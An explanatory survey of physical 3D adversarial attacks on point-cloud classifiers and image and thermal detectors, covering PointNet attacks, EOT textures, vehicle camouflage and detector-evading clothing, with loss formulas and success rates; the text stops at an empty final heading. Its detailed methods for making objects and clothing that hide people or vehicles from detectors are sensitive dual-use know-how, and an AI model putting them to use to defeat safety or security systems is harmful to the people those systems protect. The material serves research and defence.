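# Physically realisable 3D adversarial examples: why attacks on point clouds and meshes are hard to make stealthy

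## What a 3D adversarial object is and what it must survive

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong answer. In the most familiar cases, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small to see, and an image classifier mislabels it. With a 3D adversarial object, the attacker instead alters the surface of something like a vase or a chair, makes the altered version, and puts it where a camera, a depth scanner or a LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) will capture it. The attack works if the recognition model that receives the captured data mislabels the object.

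An adversarial shape is fairly easy to make digitally, because an attacker can move individual points anywhere. A printed object, however, must hold together as a solid, and the sensor takes new measurements of it. Printing and scanning often erase changes too small to notice, so the changes that reach the model are often visible. Most research on physical 3D attacks is an attempt to get around this trade-off.

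### Point clouds and meshes

A point cloud is an unordered set of 3D coordinates sampled from an object's surface. A mesh describes the surface itself using vertices and the triangles that join them.

A cube 10 cm on each side can be stored as a mesh with eight vertices, one per corner, and twelve triangles, two per face. Each triangle is a list of three vertex numbers, so the file records exactly where the surface is. As a point cloud, the same cube might be 1,024 points scattered over its six faces, about 170 per face. The point cloud doesn't record which points are neighbours or where the edges are, and it probably contains none of the corners. Sampling the same cube again would produce 1,024 different points.

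Sensors produce point clouds, but printers and design software need meshes, so any physical attack on a point-cloud model has to go through a mesh. *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes the mesh as the bridge between digital and physical space.

Most experiments on printed shapes start from ModelNet40, a public collection of 12,311 computer-aided-design models in 40 categories, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (2023) links the unrealistic look of many early adversarial point clouds to the fact that these models were drawn rather than scanned by a sensor.

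### From points to a label

Three classifiers turn up again and again as the victim model, the model that the attacker is trying to fool. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, set out to classify a raw list of coordinates, and the difficulty was order: the same n points can arrive in n! different sequences, and the label must not depend on which. Their network passes every point separately through the same small function h, which turns three coordinates into K numbers (1,024 in the standard version). For each of those K numbers the network keeps only the largest value that any point produced. This step is max-pooling. A last set of layers, γ, converts the K maxima into one score per category, and the highest score gives the label:

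scores = γ( max over i of h(xᵢ) )

PointNet takes a maximum over the points' features, which gives the same result whatever order the points are in. Before this step, a side network predicts a 3×3 matrix that turns the cloud towards a standard pose. PointNet labelled 89.2% of the ModelNet40 test shapes correctly.

Max-pooling also means that a few points can decide the output. If one of the K numbers measures height, its value for the box is the height of the highest point, 10 cm. Deleting any one of the 170 points on the top face leaves that value unchanged, but lifting one of them by 2 cm raises it to 12 cm. The same lift would change an average over all 1,024 points by about 0.002 cm.

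Qi and colleagues proved a general version of this. Every cloud has a critical set of at most K points, which determines PointNet's output, and an upper-bound shape. Any cloud that contains the critical set and stays within the upper bound gets exactly the same scores. They offered the theorem as an explanation of PointNet's robustness, and it explains robustness to accidental damage well. With half the points missing at random, accuracy fell by only 3.8 percentage points. An attacker can use the same theorem to identify which points are worth moving and the region beyond which one extra point changes a feature.

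The bound alone is weak, since with K = 1,024 and 1,024 input points, every point could be critical. Experiments show that few points matter in practice. Qi and colleagues plotted the critical sets and saw a sparse skeleton of each object. In *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020) made PointNet label a bed as a glass box by moving 15 of 1,024 points. Across ModelNet40, their attack moved about 4% of the points, or about 40 per object, and reached an attack success rate (the share of attempts that give the wrong output the attacker sought) above 89%.

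PointNet processes each point separately until the pooling step, so it captures little local shape. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by running a small PointNet on neighbourhoods of points. It first picks well-spread centres by farthest point sampling, in which each new centre is the point farthest from all the centres so far. It then groups the points within a set radius of each centre and runs the small PointNet on each group, using coordinates relative to the centre. This produces a smaller cloud of centres with features attached, and the network repeats the procedure until one vector describes the whole shape.

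*Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduces DGCNN, a network that links each point to its nearest neighbours. For each link, it computes a feature from the point's position and the offset to the neighbour, then keeps the maximum over each point's links. At the next layer, it redraws the links between points with similar features, so two wing tips can become neighbours even though they are far apart on the aeroplane. A final pooling over all points gives the label.

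PointNet++ and DGCNN still take maxima internally, and using information from neighbouring points does not guarantee that they resist attack. Zhang and colleagues altered meshes and sampled fresh points from them, which fooled PointNet++ in 98% of attempts, PointNet in 90% and DGCNN in 59%.

### The attacker's problem

Nearly every attack on these models solves some version of one optimisation problem. Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, state it for meshes:

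minimise over M′:  L( S(M′), t ) + β · R( M′, M )

M is the original mesh and M′ the altered one. S samples a point cloud from the altered surface. L is the attack loss, which is low when the victim model gives that cloud the attacker's target label t, and R is a penalty for visible change. The weight β sets the relative importance of L and R. An attack directly on a point cloud has the same form without S.

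The attack loss can be simple. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Xiang, Qi and Li, 2018) takes the highest score among the other categories, subtracts the target category's score, and replaces negative results with zero. Once the target category has the highest score, the loss is zero and only the penalty is left to reduce. Miao and colleagues use cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss for classifiers, with the target label in place of the true one.

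The choice of R is where the attacks mostly differ. A common ingredient is the Chamfer distance. For two clouds P and Q, write d(p, Q) for the squared distance from a point p to the nearest point of Q. Then

Chamfer(P, Q) = average of d(p, Q) over all p in P + average of d(q, P) over all q in Q

The Chamfer distance needs no one-to-one matching between points, so it works even when the clouds differ in size. One badly placed point barely changes it because it is an average. Xiang and colleagues measure it in one direction only, while Kim and colleagues use unsquared distances and take the larger of the two directional values instead of their sum, so their values are not interchangeable. Other penalties measure properties of the surface itself, such as its Gaussian curvature, the product of the two principal curvatures at a point.

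When β is high, the altered object stays close to the original but the attack tends to fail, and when β is low, the attack succeeds but the object looks wrong. Attackers usually search for a workable value automatically; Miao and colleagues run ten rounds of binary search. A success rate is therefore of little use without a measure of how much the attack changed the object.

To solve the problem efficiently, the attacker needs gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if each coordinate moved slightly. A white-box attack uses the victim model's parameters and gradients. A black-box attack works without them, often by optimising the object against a different model in the hope that the victim makes the same mistake. Most published results on printed shapes assume white-box access, which favours the attacker.

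Results also depend on whether an attack is targeted. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack can produce any of the 39 wrong labels on ModelNet40. Xiang and colleagues found untargeted attacks easier with their methods and limited their paper to targeted ones. Kim and colleagues studied untargeted attacks, so their 89% was easier to reach than the same figure would be for a targeted attack.

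### From file to object and back

Suppose the attacker wants the 10 cm box itself to fool PointNet. Its twelve triangles are too few for subtle changes, so the attacker divides the surface into about 2,000 small ones, as Zhang and colleagues did in their main tests, and optimises a pattern of shallow bumps.

A mesh has to be a closed solid before it can be printed. Many ModelNet40 meshes have gaps, or faces that join in ways no solid's could. Repair closes the gaps and also helps the attack. Zhang and colleagues' attack succeeded on 85.4% of repaired meshes and 57.2% of unrepaired ones. Optimisation can introduce new faults, such as self-intersections, where parts of the mesh pass through each other. These can prevent the mesh from being printed.

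If the attack was made on a point cloud, software must also rebuild a surface from the points. This turns an outlier, a point noticeably off the surface formed by its neighbours, into a spike or removes it. In earlier experiments that Zhang and colleagues review, the attack success rate fell at this step from 100% to under 10% in most cases, before anything was printed.

Printing smooths away detail finer than the machine's resolution and adds some texture. Scanning then replaces the designer's geometry with measurements. The scanner adds noise and misses surfaces it cannot reach, such as the underside of a box on a table. It also spaces its points unevenly, which Qi and colleagues attribute to perspective, distance from the sensor and motion. Rough surfaces are even harder to scan accurately. Miao and colleagues say earlier attacks performed poorly in physical tests partly because dense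 deformations and self-intersections kept the scanner from capturing the surface correctly.

The scan may hold far more points than the classifier accepts, so software cuts it down to 1,024, centres it and scales it to fit a sphere of radius one. A good deal disappears here. Absolute size goes, since a 10 cm box and a 1 m box now give the same input. So does the identity of the points. A digital attack can shift "point 417" by a chosen amount, but a new scan has no point 417. (Point order never mattered to PointNet in any case.)

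Sampling loses fine detail most easily. The box has a surface area of 600 cm², so each of 1,024 random points represents a little over half a square centimetre. A low bump 4 mm across would receive no points in about four samplings out of five, and PointNet would then receive the data of an ordinary box. A dent 3 cm across would receive about twelve points each time, but anyone who picked up the box would notice it.

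The object's pose also changes. During training, Qi and colleagues rotated the ModelNet40 shapes only about the vertical axis and jittered each point with random noise of standard deviation 0.02, which on this box is roughly 1.7 mm. Training therefore covered boxes lying on their side less well than random roughness of a millimetre or two. Attackers respond by optimising over many poses at once, for instance with expectation over transformation (EOT), which maximises average success over random views.

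In *Hide in Thicket*, Lou, Jia and colleagues (2024) name three sources of adversarial effect that do not survive this chain: outliers, movements of points that don't change the shape, and rigid transformations (turning, shifting or rescaling the whole object). A physical attack must therefore deform the shape itself, at a scale coarse enough to show up in a thousand points.

### Digital, pseudo-physical and physical tests

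Researchers use three kinds of test, and only the physical test covers the whole chain. In a digital test, they feed the optimised cloud or mesh straight to the model. In a pseudo-physical test, they use a computer to sample new points from the adversarial mesh, which may itself be a reconstruction from points. This resampling destroys most point-based attacks. In a physical test, they make the object, capture it with a real sensor and classify the captured data.

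An attack's success rate can depend heavily on how it is tested. The KNN attack, which penalises points that lie far from their neighbours, fooled PointNet in 99.68% of attempts in the digital, untargeted comparison by Lou and colleagues, but in only 14.78% in the pseudo-physical, targeted comparison by Zhang and colleagues. Part of that gap comes from the harder goal of a targeted attack, but most of it is consistent with the sharp drop in success that Zhang and colleagues describe on reconstruction.

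Physical tests are slow, so they cover few objects, and it matters how the researchers chose them. Zhang and colleagues printed and scanned 15 meshes that had already succeeded in the pseudo-physical test, and 12 of them (80%) still fooled PointNet. The 80% therefore excludes meshes that failed the earlier test. Multiplying it by that test's 90% success rate suggests roughly 72% for the whole process, but 15 objects are too few for a precise estimate.

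### What "stealthy" can mean

An attacker can alter a photograph by changing the three colour values of each pixel while leaving every outline in place. A bare point cloud has no colour or texture. As Lou and colleagues stress, it contains only positions, so every change is a change of position, and any point moved off the surface shows up as a bump or a stray dot. The only nearly invisible change is to slide points along the surface. *Adversarial shape perturbations on 3D point clouds* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019) describes an earlier attack of this kind as extremely imperceptible, but resampling undoes it. Painting the printed object does not help either, because a model that takes only coordinates receives no colour information.

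Papers on the subject use "stealthy", "natural" and "imperceptible" for at least three different properties. The strictest is that the object looks unchanged to someone who knows the original. Researchers use distance measures to approximate that judgement, but imperfectly, and Zhang and colleagues name the lack of a measure that matches human perception of 3D similarity as a limit on the whole field. Researchers disagree even about whether a particular attack is noticeable. Xiang and colleagues called their shifted points unnoticeable, but Zhang and colleagues found the point clouds from the same paper messy, with outliers that people could easily spot.

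A looser standard requires only that the result look like a plausible object. Besides shifting points, Xiang and colleagues added one to three small clusters, shaped like balls or miniature aeroplanes, next to the original. They left these visible and relied on people finding them unremarkable. They conceded that how to carry out their attack with scattered extra points in the real world was an open question. In *Generating Unrestricted 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a generative network to produce realistic adversarial shapes from scratch. Lou and colleagues take a middle position, that a change can pass unnoticed if the shape remains reasonable. Plausibility may be the standard that matters for a bystander who has never seen the original vase.

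The remaining sense concerns software. An adversarial cloud may have to get past an automatic defence before it reaches the classifier, and four defences recur in the experiments:

- SRS (simple random sampling) discards points at random.
- SOR (statistical outlier removal) discards points that lie unusually far from their nearest neighbours.
- DUP-Net removes outliers and then uses a network to fill the cloud in more densely.
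- IF-Defense estimates the clean underlying surface as an implicit function and restores the points to it.

An attack that gets past a filter can still produce objects that people easily notice. In figures compiled by Zhang and colleagues, the point-shifting attack of Xiang and colleagues reduced PointNet's accuracy to zero, but SOR alone restored it to 82.8%. Zhang and colleagues' own attack moves the vertices of a mesh and leaves hardly any outliers. Against it, SOR raised accuracy only from 4.3% to 5.7%, although IF-Defense restored it to 65.6%. Miao and colleagues, who compared the objects themselves, describe those produced by this mesh attack as so distorted that people would easily notice them.

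## Textures and shapes that fool a camera from many angles

Ordinary cameras record colour, which point-cloud classifiers don't use, and the first 3D-printed adversarial objects relied on colour alone. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) kept the shape of a model turtle but changed its surface colours so that an image classifier labelled it a rifle from most directions.

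Other researchers had already fooled classifiers with adversarial photographs printed on paper, but the camera faced the page almost straight on. The attack usually failed when the angle, distance or lighting changed. The problem is harder with a solid object, because the camera can view it from any side.

### Averaging over views

The usual attack on a photograph looks for the small change that makes the target label most probable in that one photograph. EOT, which Athalye and colleagues introduced, replaces the single photograph with an average over many random ones:

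maximise over x′:  average over t of [ log P( y | t(x′) ) − λ · ‖ LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x)) ‖ ]

Here x is the original texture, x′ the altered one and y the target label, "rifle". Each t is a random transformation that turns a texture into a picture of the object in some pose and lighting, and P is the probability the classifier assigns to the target label for that picture. The second term penalises visible change by measuring colour differences in LAB, a colour space in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look to people. It compares pictures rather than texture files, so a change counts only to the extent that it is visible in the pictures. At each step of the optimisation, Athalye and colleagues estimated the average from 40 views, at least eight of them new.

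A hypothetical mug shows why the average matters. Its vertical bands repeat round it in groups of four, so every photograph shows one group. The attacker may lighten or darken each band by up to one unit. The score for the wrong label rises by 7 for each unit of lightening in the leftmost visible band and falls by 1 for each unit in each of the other three. The classifier switches to the wrong label once that score has risen by 3.

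For one photograph, the best choice is to lighten the first band and darken the others, which raises the score by 7 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 10. If the mug turns by one band, a darkened band moves into first place and the lightened one into second, and the change becomes −7 − 1 + 1 + 1 = −6. The next two turns also give −6, so the average over the four views is −2. Lightening all four bands raises the score by only 7 − 3 = 4, but it does so in every view.

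The robust pattern is also easier to see. The attacker could have fooled the classifier in the first view by changing each band by 0.3 units, whereas success in all four views takes at least 0.75. Athalye and colleagues found the same tendency in practice: the wider the range of transformations, the larger the change they generally needed. Their altered textures for 3D objects differed from the originals by about a hundred times as much per pixel as their altered flat images did, although the two experiments differed in more than the range of views. (Miao and colleagues later optimised against the most harmful transformations instead of the average, a method they call MaxOT.)

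### The turtle and the baseball

In simulation, Athalye and colleagues sampled every rotation of the object, small changes in its position and its distance from the camera, and plain backgrounds of different colours. For the objects they meant to print, they also simulated changes that a printer and camera might introduce. They multiplied brightness by 0.5 to 2 and each colour channel by 0.7 to 1.3, shifted both by up to 15% of the full range in either direction, and added random noise.

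The simulated test used ten 3D models with 20 random target labels each. The printed test used two objects, the turtle and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso.

| Test | Views | Target label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 simulated objects | 100 renderings each | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle | 100 photographs | 82% | 2% |
| Printed baseball | 100 photographs | 59% | 10% |

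The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly in all the photographs, so printing alone doesn't explain the errors. After "rifle", the most common labels for the turtle were "revolver" and then "holster". In simulation, results varied widely around the average, and the attack worked much less well on a long tail of objects. The physical evidence is thin because it comes from two objects and one classifier, and the attackers had full access to that classifier's gradients. They also took the photographs while walking round the objects, rather than from randomly sampled viewpoints.

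Athalye and colleagues' only requirement for stealth was that people could still clearly identify the object. They describe many of their examples as imperceptible and others as noticeable, but report no test with observers.

### How a change in the picture reaches the surface

To use EOT, the attacker has to calculate how each spot of paint affects the classifier's output. Backpropagation through the classifier gives gradients for the pixels of the picture. The attacker then has to carry those gradients back to the paint through the renderer, the program that turns a 3D model into a picture. A differentiable renderer makes this possible.

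When the pose and lighting are fixed, the gradient for a texture is easy to compute, because each pixel is a weighted mix of a few texels (the pixels of the texture file) plus a constant. Suppose a pixel takes 75% of its colour from one texel and 25% from its neighbour, and brightening the pixel by one unit would lower the loss by 4. Brightening the first texel by one unit then lowers the loss by 3, and brightening the second by one unit lowers it by 1. A texel's gradient is the sum of these contributions over every pixel that shows it. Athalye and colleagues modified an ordinary renderer to output which texels each pixel came from, and recomputed that map for every new pose.

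A vertex affects the picture less directly. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *MeshAdv*, altered both the shapes and the textures of meshes, using a renderer in which the brightness of a triangle depends on the angle at which light strikes it:

brightness = ambient light + sum over lights of [ strength × max( 0, cosine of the angle between the light and the triangle's normal ) ]

A triangle's normal is the direction it faces. Moving a vertex tilts the triangles that meet there, which changes their normals and therefore their brightness. If light strikes a triangle at 60° to its normal, tilting the triangle 2° towards the light raises the cosine of that angle from 0.50 to 0.53, so the triangle receives 6% more direct light. If the triangle faced the light squarely, a 2° tilt would change its brightness by less than 0.1%.

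Edges are harder because, as a vertex moves, a pixel near the triangle's edge keeps its colour until the edge crosses it, and then the colour jumps. The gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, so it gives the attacker no direction to follow. *Can 3D Adversarial Logos Cloak Humans?* (2020) explains that the Neural 3D Mesh Renderer, which Xiao and colleagues also used, avoids this by treating the jump as a gradual change when it computes gradients. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a newer renderer on vehicles. This renderer blurs the edges with a smooth curve and treats overlapping surfaces as partly transparent.

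Such renderers are fast because they omit some physical effects. The one in *MeshAdv* assumes matt surfaces, ignores shadows and light reflected between surfaces, and does not model a printer or a camera. Athalye and colleagues found significant colour errors even in the best commercial 3D printing, and the errors varied from print to print. They accounted for these errors, and for the camera's response to light, with the random changes of colour, brightness and noise described above. They predicted that a more accurate printer, or a better model of its colours, would have let them make smaller adversarial changes. An attacker who models the physical world less accurately therefore needs a more visible pattern.

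More recent work tries to reduce this problem with better rendering. Liu and colleagues model how a surface reflects light arriving from each direction. *R-PGA* (2026) uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft-edged blobs, each with its own position, shape, opacity and colour. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) renders the unpainted parts of a vehicle more realistically, and credits this with helping the painted parts work in the real world.

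### Changing the shape instead

Xiao and colleagues tested whether an attacker could fool an image classifier without painting the object. They took untextured models from seven categories, including aeroplanes, bicycles and sofas. For each category, they chose 72 combinations of camera and lighting under which two classifiers gave the right label. They then tried to get every picture classified as each of the other six categories, first by moving vertices and then by recolouring triangles.

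Changes to either shape or texture fooled the classifiers almost every time from a fixed viewpoint. Shape changes succeeded in 100% of attempts against DenseNet and 99.8% against Inception-v3, the network that Athalye and colleagues had attacked. Texture changes succeeded in 99.8% and 100% of attempts, respectively.

It's harder to say whether the change in colour or in shape is more visible, because the two measurements have no common unit. On average, the attack altered the colour of each triangle by about 0.01 on a scale where 1 is full brightness, or roughly three of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. For shape, Xiao and colleagues measured how much neighbouring vertices moved in different directions. Penalising this made the dents smooth. The largest movements were on strongly curved parts near the camera, such as edges, where a small displacement changes the shading most.

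In a user study, 49 participants saw altered pictures for two seconds at a time and chose between the true category and the one the attacker was aiming for. They chose correctly in 99.3% of trials. This shows that the objects stayed recognisable, but not whether anyone noticed the changes. An aeroplane with an obviously dented wing would also pass this test, because it would still be easy to tell from a bicycle.

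Success fell once the camera moved. For shape changes, Xiao and colleagues optimised over 5, 10 or 15 views and then tested 20 new views from the same range of horizontal angles:

| Views used in the attack | 15° range | 35° range | 60° range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

Even with 15 views, the *MeshAdv* attack succeeded less than half the time over a 60° range. The simulated textures of Athalye and colleagues succeeded 83.4% of the time over all rotations. These results don't fairly compare shape with colour, because EOT drew new views throughout the optimisation, while *MeshAdv* used a small fixed set. Adding views clearly helped *MeshAdv*, and the table doesn't show where the improvement would stop.

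Xiao and colleagues then rendered the altered shapes in Mitsuba, a slower and more realistic program, with the same camera and lights. The classifiers still gave a wrong label about 60% of the time, but seldom the one the attacker had chosen. In a harder version, the attackers didn't know the camera and lighting settings, so they estimated the camera's position from the object's outline and the lighting from its shading. They also varied both estimates at random during the optimisation. With this method they got an aeroplane labelled a hammerhead shark and used an altered rabbit figure to hide a chair from an object detector, but these were single demonstrations and don't give a success rate.

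*MeshAdv* tested only shape in Mitsuba, so it doesn't directly compare how well shape and texture transfer to another renderer. It also didn't include any printed objects. The closest evidence for texture is the turtle, whose paint still worked when moved from a simple renderer to real photographs, a much larger change than switching renderers. However, Athalye and colleagues had prepared the turtle for that change, while the *MeshAdv* shapes in the first Mitsuba test had no such preparation.

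### Why colour gives an attacker more room

Part of the difference is that a texture gives an attacker more values to adjust than a shape does. The texture that Liu and colleagues optimised has 512 by 512 texels with three colour values each, or almost 800,000 values in total. A box divided into 2,000 triangles has about 1,000 vertices and so about 3,000 coordinates. The attacker can also set each colour almost independently of the rest, but each vertex belongs to several triangles, and moving it too far causes spikes or self-intersections.

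Colour also affects the image more reliably than a shallow dent does. A dark patch stays darker than a light one beside it under most lighting, while a dent is visible mainly through its shading and can almost vanish when the light moves. Paint doesn't change the object's shape, so the painted object is no harder to print than the original.

People also expect many surfaces to have patterns. An attacker can add blotches to a turtle's shell or a camouflage jacket without making it look strange, but dents in a chair seat are harder to explain. But Xiao and colleagues point out that a pattern on an otherwise plain surface may give the attack away, which was one of their reasons for changing shapes.

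### Camouflage for vehicles and clothing

EOT and differentiable rendering are now standard tools. Liu and colleagues call them relatively mature ways to handle changes in view and lighting. They think the main obstacle is that a pattern optimised against one model often fails against others. Most recent attacks target object detectors, which find objects in a scene and draw boxes round them. An attack usually counts as a success if the detector misses the object or gives it too low a confidence score, so success rates for hiding a car aren't comparable with those for getting a turtle classified as a rifle.

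Liu and colleagues covered a simulated car with an optimised texture and photographed it from all sides, at angles up to 50° above the horizontal and distances of 5 to 40 metres. They penalised sharp colour differences between neighbouring texels to make the attack more effective, because a moving camera blurs or distorts fine detail. Without the penalty, the attack's success rate against convolutional detectors fell from 82.1% to 67.9%.

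That result makes stealth harder, because a moving camera loses the fine noise that can alter a photograph without visibly changing it. Broad, smooth areas of colour survive, but people will almost certainly see these on a car, so the attacker has to hope that the pattern looks ordinary. When Liu and colleagues wrapped a 1:18 scale model in printed film, the attack succeeded 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the type of detector. These rates were roughly ten percentage points lower than in simulation. The experiments measured how vision models responded to the pattern but did not test whether people noticed it.

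People already accept camouflage patterns on clothing. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) builds a pattern for a T-shirt and trousers from small tiles in a fixed set of colours. The optimisation adjusts the shapes inside each tile and chooses where each tile goes, with penalties for visible joins. The colours and blotchy shapes make the result look like camouflage. In simulated scenes, the clothing hid its wearer from several detectors with an average success rate of 86.2%, and the researchers also had it made and tested it on real people. The optimisation doesn't measure whether an observer would find the clothing odd, and camouflage attracts attention in some places anyway.

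As with shapes, researchers often use a formula in place of human observers. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of adversarial attacks, lists several image-similarity scores that stand in for human judgement. *VFACamou* (2026), another clothing attack, compares the pattern's colours with those of the surroundings. A passer-by might still notice clothes that score well, because the score only measures how closely the colours match.

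Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, give human judgement more weight. They define stealthiness as looking realistic and fitting in with the scene, which allows a complete repainting, and they report that their vehicles look stealthier to people than those from earlier attacks. They try two styles. One copies the colours around the vehicle, which suits a still image but would mean repainting a moving vehicle for every new background. The other imitates something common to that type of scene, such as sky for an aeroplane. Most of their evidence comes from edited images, and they describe the transfer to real objects as promising.

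An attacker can avoid much of the trade-off when the camera and the observer detect different kinds of light. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, fixed 36 squares of heat-insulating aerogel, each 6 cm across and 6 mm thick, to the inside of a coat. A thermal camera shows them as a pattern of black squares, but people looking at the coat can't see them. In videos of volunteers turning through a full circle, the coat hid the wearer from the detector in 80% of images indoors and 77% outdoors, compared with 27% and 23% for squares placed at random. Success dropped quickly beyond eight metres, and by about 20 percentage points when the wearer crossed their arms. Zhu and colleagues say the coat looks ordinary in visible light, but they didn't ask observers whether the padding showed.

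## Adversarial point clouds rebuilt as printed objects

The earliest attacks on point-cloud classifiers moved or added individual points in a file. Two later groups rebuilt such clouds as solid surfaces, printed some of them and scanned the prints.

### Moving and adding points

Xiang and colleagues attacked PointNet using 25 test objects from each of the ten largest ModelNet40 categories. They tried to get each object classified as each of the other nine categories, for a total of 2,250 attempts.

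In their simplest attack, every point may move in any direction. The penalty is the L2 norm of the movements, which is the square root of the sum of the squared distances the points move. All 2,250 attempts succeeded, and the norm averaged 0.30 for objects that fit inside a sphere of radius one.

Very different changes can produce that figure. For the 10 cm box, one unit is 8.7 cm, so a norm of 0.30 could mean that all 1,024 points moved about 0.8 mm each, or that only ten points moved about 8 mm each. The second change would look like a box with ten stray dots around it.

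PointNet's max-pooling favours the second kind of change. A point that supplies none of the maxima has zero gradient, so the attack loss doesn't move it. The penalty doesn't tie points to their neighbours, so the points that do move leave the surface separately. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019) observed in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* that attacks without suitable constraints tend to move a small share of the points a long way. When they filtered out the 1% of points that looked most like outliers, about ten per object, the success rate of Xiang and colleagues' attack fell from 100% to 1.4%.

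The successful patterns were also specific to one trained network. Xiang and colleagues gave their shifted clouds to a second PointNet, trained from different starting weights, and it misclassified only 5.5% of them.

Xiang and colleagues' other attacks added new points without moving the original ones. The new points started on top of critical points, the ones that determine PointNet's output, and the optimisation then moved the new points. Every attempt succeeded. With a penalty on the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any new point to the original cloud, the attack added 88 points on average. With a one-way Chamfer penalty it added 51, but the outliers were more obvious.

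Adding a single compact cluster succeeded in 78.8% of attempts, and adding three succeeded in 99.3%. The single cluster had to be large, averaging 0.54 units across, or nearly 5 cm beside the 10 cm box. With three clusters, each was about 1.6 cm across at that scale. Miniature aeroplanes succeeded less often, at 54.6% for one and 97.3% for three. Xiang and colleagues chose aeroplanes to imitate small drones hovering around the object, which is one of the few ways to physically add a shape that doesn't touch it.

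### The KNN attack: keeping points near their neighbours

Tsai, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models*, wanted clouds that software could turn into printable objects. Their KNN attack, which they aimed at PointNet++, minimises

attack loss + 5 × one-way Chamfer distance + 3 × KNN penalty

The KNN penalty looks for points that have strayed from their neighbours:

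KNN penalty = average over all points p of [ w(p) × d(p) ]

Here d(p) is the average squared distance from p to its k nearest neighbours. The weight w(p) is 1 if d(p) exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Tsai and colleagues set the threshold at 1.1 times the standard deviation of all the d values, so ordinary gaps between points incur no penalty.

This removes the worst outliers but does little to reduce roughness. Suppose a point on a flat face has neighbours 4 mm away. If it rises by 1 mm, the squared distances go from 16 to 17 mm², an increase of about 6%, which may not cross the threshold. Many points can therefore move up and down slightly with almost no penalty. Wen and colleagues found that the KNN attack's results looked rugged, as one would expect from this arithmetic.

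Tsai and colleagues also cap the length of each movement. If a movement would take a point into the object, they either cancel it or project it onto the surface, which keeps only the sideways part. They do this because a scanner can't see points inside a solid, so those points would be missing from the reconstruction. However, the rules let the surface swell much more easily than dent, and resampling can undo the sideways movement that projection keeps.

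The attack also has two features meant to help it survive resampling. Each optimisation step uses a different random subset of the points, so the result can't depend on one particular selection. The optimisation also continues until the target category's score leads by 15, well beyond what is needed to change the label.

Tsai and colleagues tested 120 objects, 20 from each of six categories. They used only objects that PointNet++ classified correctly and that their software could rebuild from the unaltered points. In the digital test, untargeted attacks almost always worked. With a random target label, success against the 1,024-point classifier averaged about 72% across the categories, ranging from 16% for bottles to 95% for aeroplanes. Tsai and colleagues thought the points on bottles might have needed to move further than the limits allowed.

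### GeoA3: matching the curvature

Wen and colleagues started from how people see shapes. They argue that people judge a point cloud mostly by its outline and depth, so a stray point makes it look spiky. Their attack, GeoA3, therefore penalises changes in the local shape of the surface:

penalty = Chamfer distance + 0.1 × Hausdorff distance + curvature difference

The Hausdorff term penalises single outliers. If one of 1,024 points strays by 0.1 units, the Chamfer distance rises by only about 0.00001. The Hausdorff distance, which Wen and colleagues also square, rises to 0.01, about a thousand times as much.

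For the curvature term, they compute a number κ at each point p from its 16 nearest neighbours:

κ(p) = average over neighbours q of | cosine of the angle between the line from p to q and the normal at p |

On a flat face, the direction to every neighbour is at right angles to the normal, so κ is zero. κ rises to 0.71 if one point is lifted until its neighbours lie 45° below it, but stays close to zero if the whole area rises in a gentle swell. The curvature difference is the average of (κ′(p′) − κ(p))², where p′ is an altered point and p is the nearest original one. Because the term compares the altered surface with the original, it doesn't flatten the edges of a chair or the rim of a bottle.

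This κ is a rough proxy for mean curvature, not Gaussian curvature. For instance, a smooth cylinder has a κ above zero, although its Gaussian curvature is zero.

GeoA3 succeeded in every attempt in its digital test against PointNet. Wen and colleagues also showed 128 people pictures of an original cloud beside two adversarial versions, one made by GeoA3 and one by Xiang and colleagues' attack, and asked which looked more like the original. People chose the GeoA3 version in 82% of 1,500 trials. GeoA3 was therefore the less noticeable of the two, but the study didn't test whether people could tell a GeoA3 cloud from an unaltered one, and it used pictures of points rather than physical objects.

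### A version meant to survive resampling

GeoA3 can still succeed partly by rearranging points on an unchanged surface. Wen and colleagues therefore made a second version for physical use, which they call Geo₊A³-IterNormPro. It adds a penalty for uneven spacing, computed in small balls centred on the points:

uniformity penalty = average over balls of [ (m − m̄)² / m̄ × average of (s − s̄)² / s̄ ]

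Here m is the number of points in the ball, and m̄ is the number it would hold if the points were evenly spread. The distance from a point in the ball to its nearest neighbour is s, and s̄ is its value under even spacing. If the attack crowds 12 points into a ball that should hold six, the first factor is 36 / 6 = 6. If the ball holds six points, the factor is zero.

The other addition controls the direction of movement. At every step, the attack does the following:

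1. It moves all the points along the gradient, as usual.
2. For each moved point, it finds the nearest point of the original cloud and measures the offset between them.
3. It keeps only the part of that offset along the original surface's normal, and puts the point there.

If a gradient step moves a point 1 mm sideways and 1 mm outwards, the attack discards the sideways movement and keeps the outward one. This leaves a pattern of raised and lowered points, which a new sampling of the surface could in principle capture. For inward movements, the KNN attack instead keeps only the sideways part.

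### How reconstruction destroys the pattern

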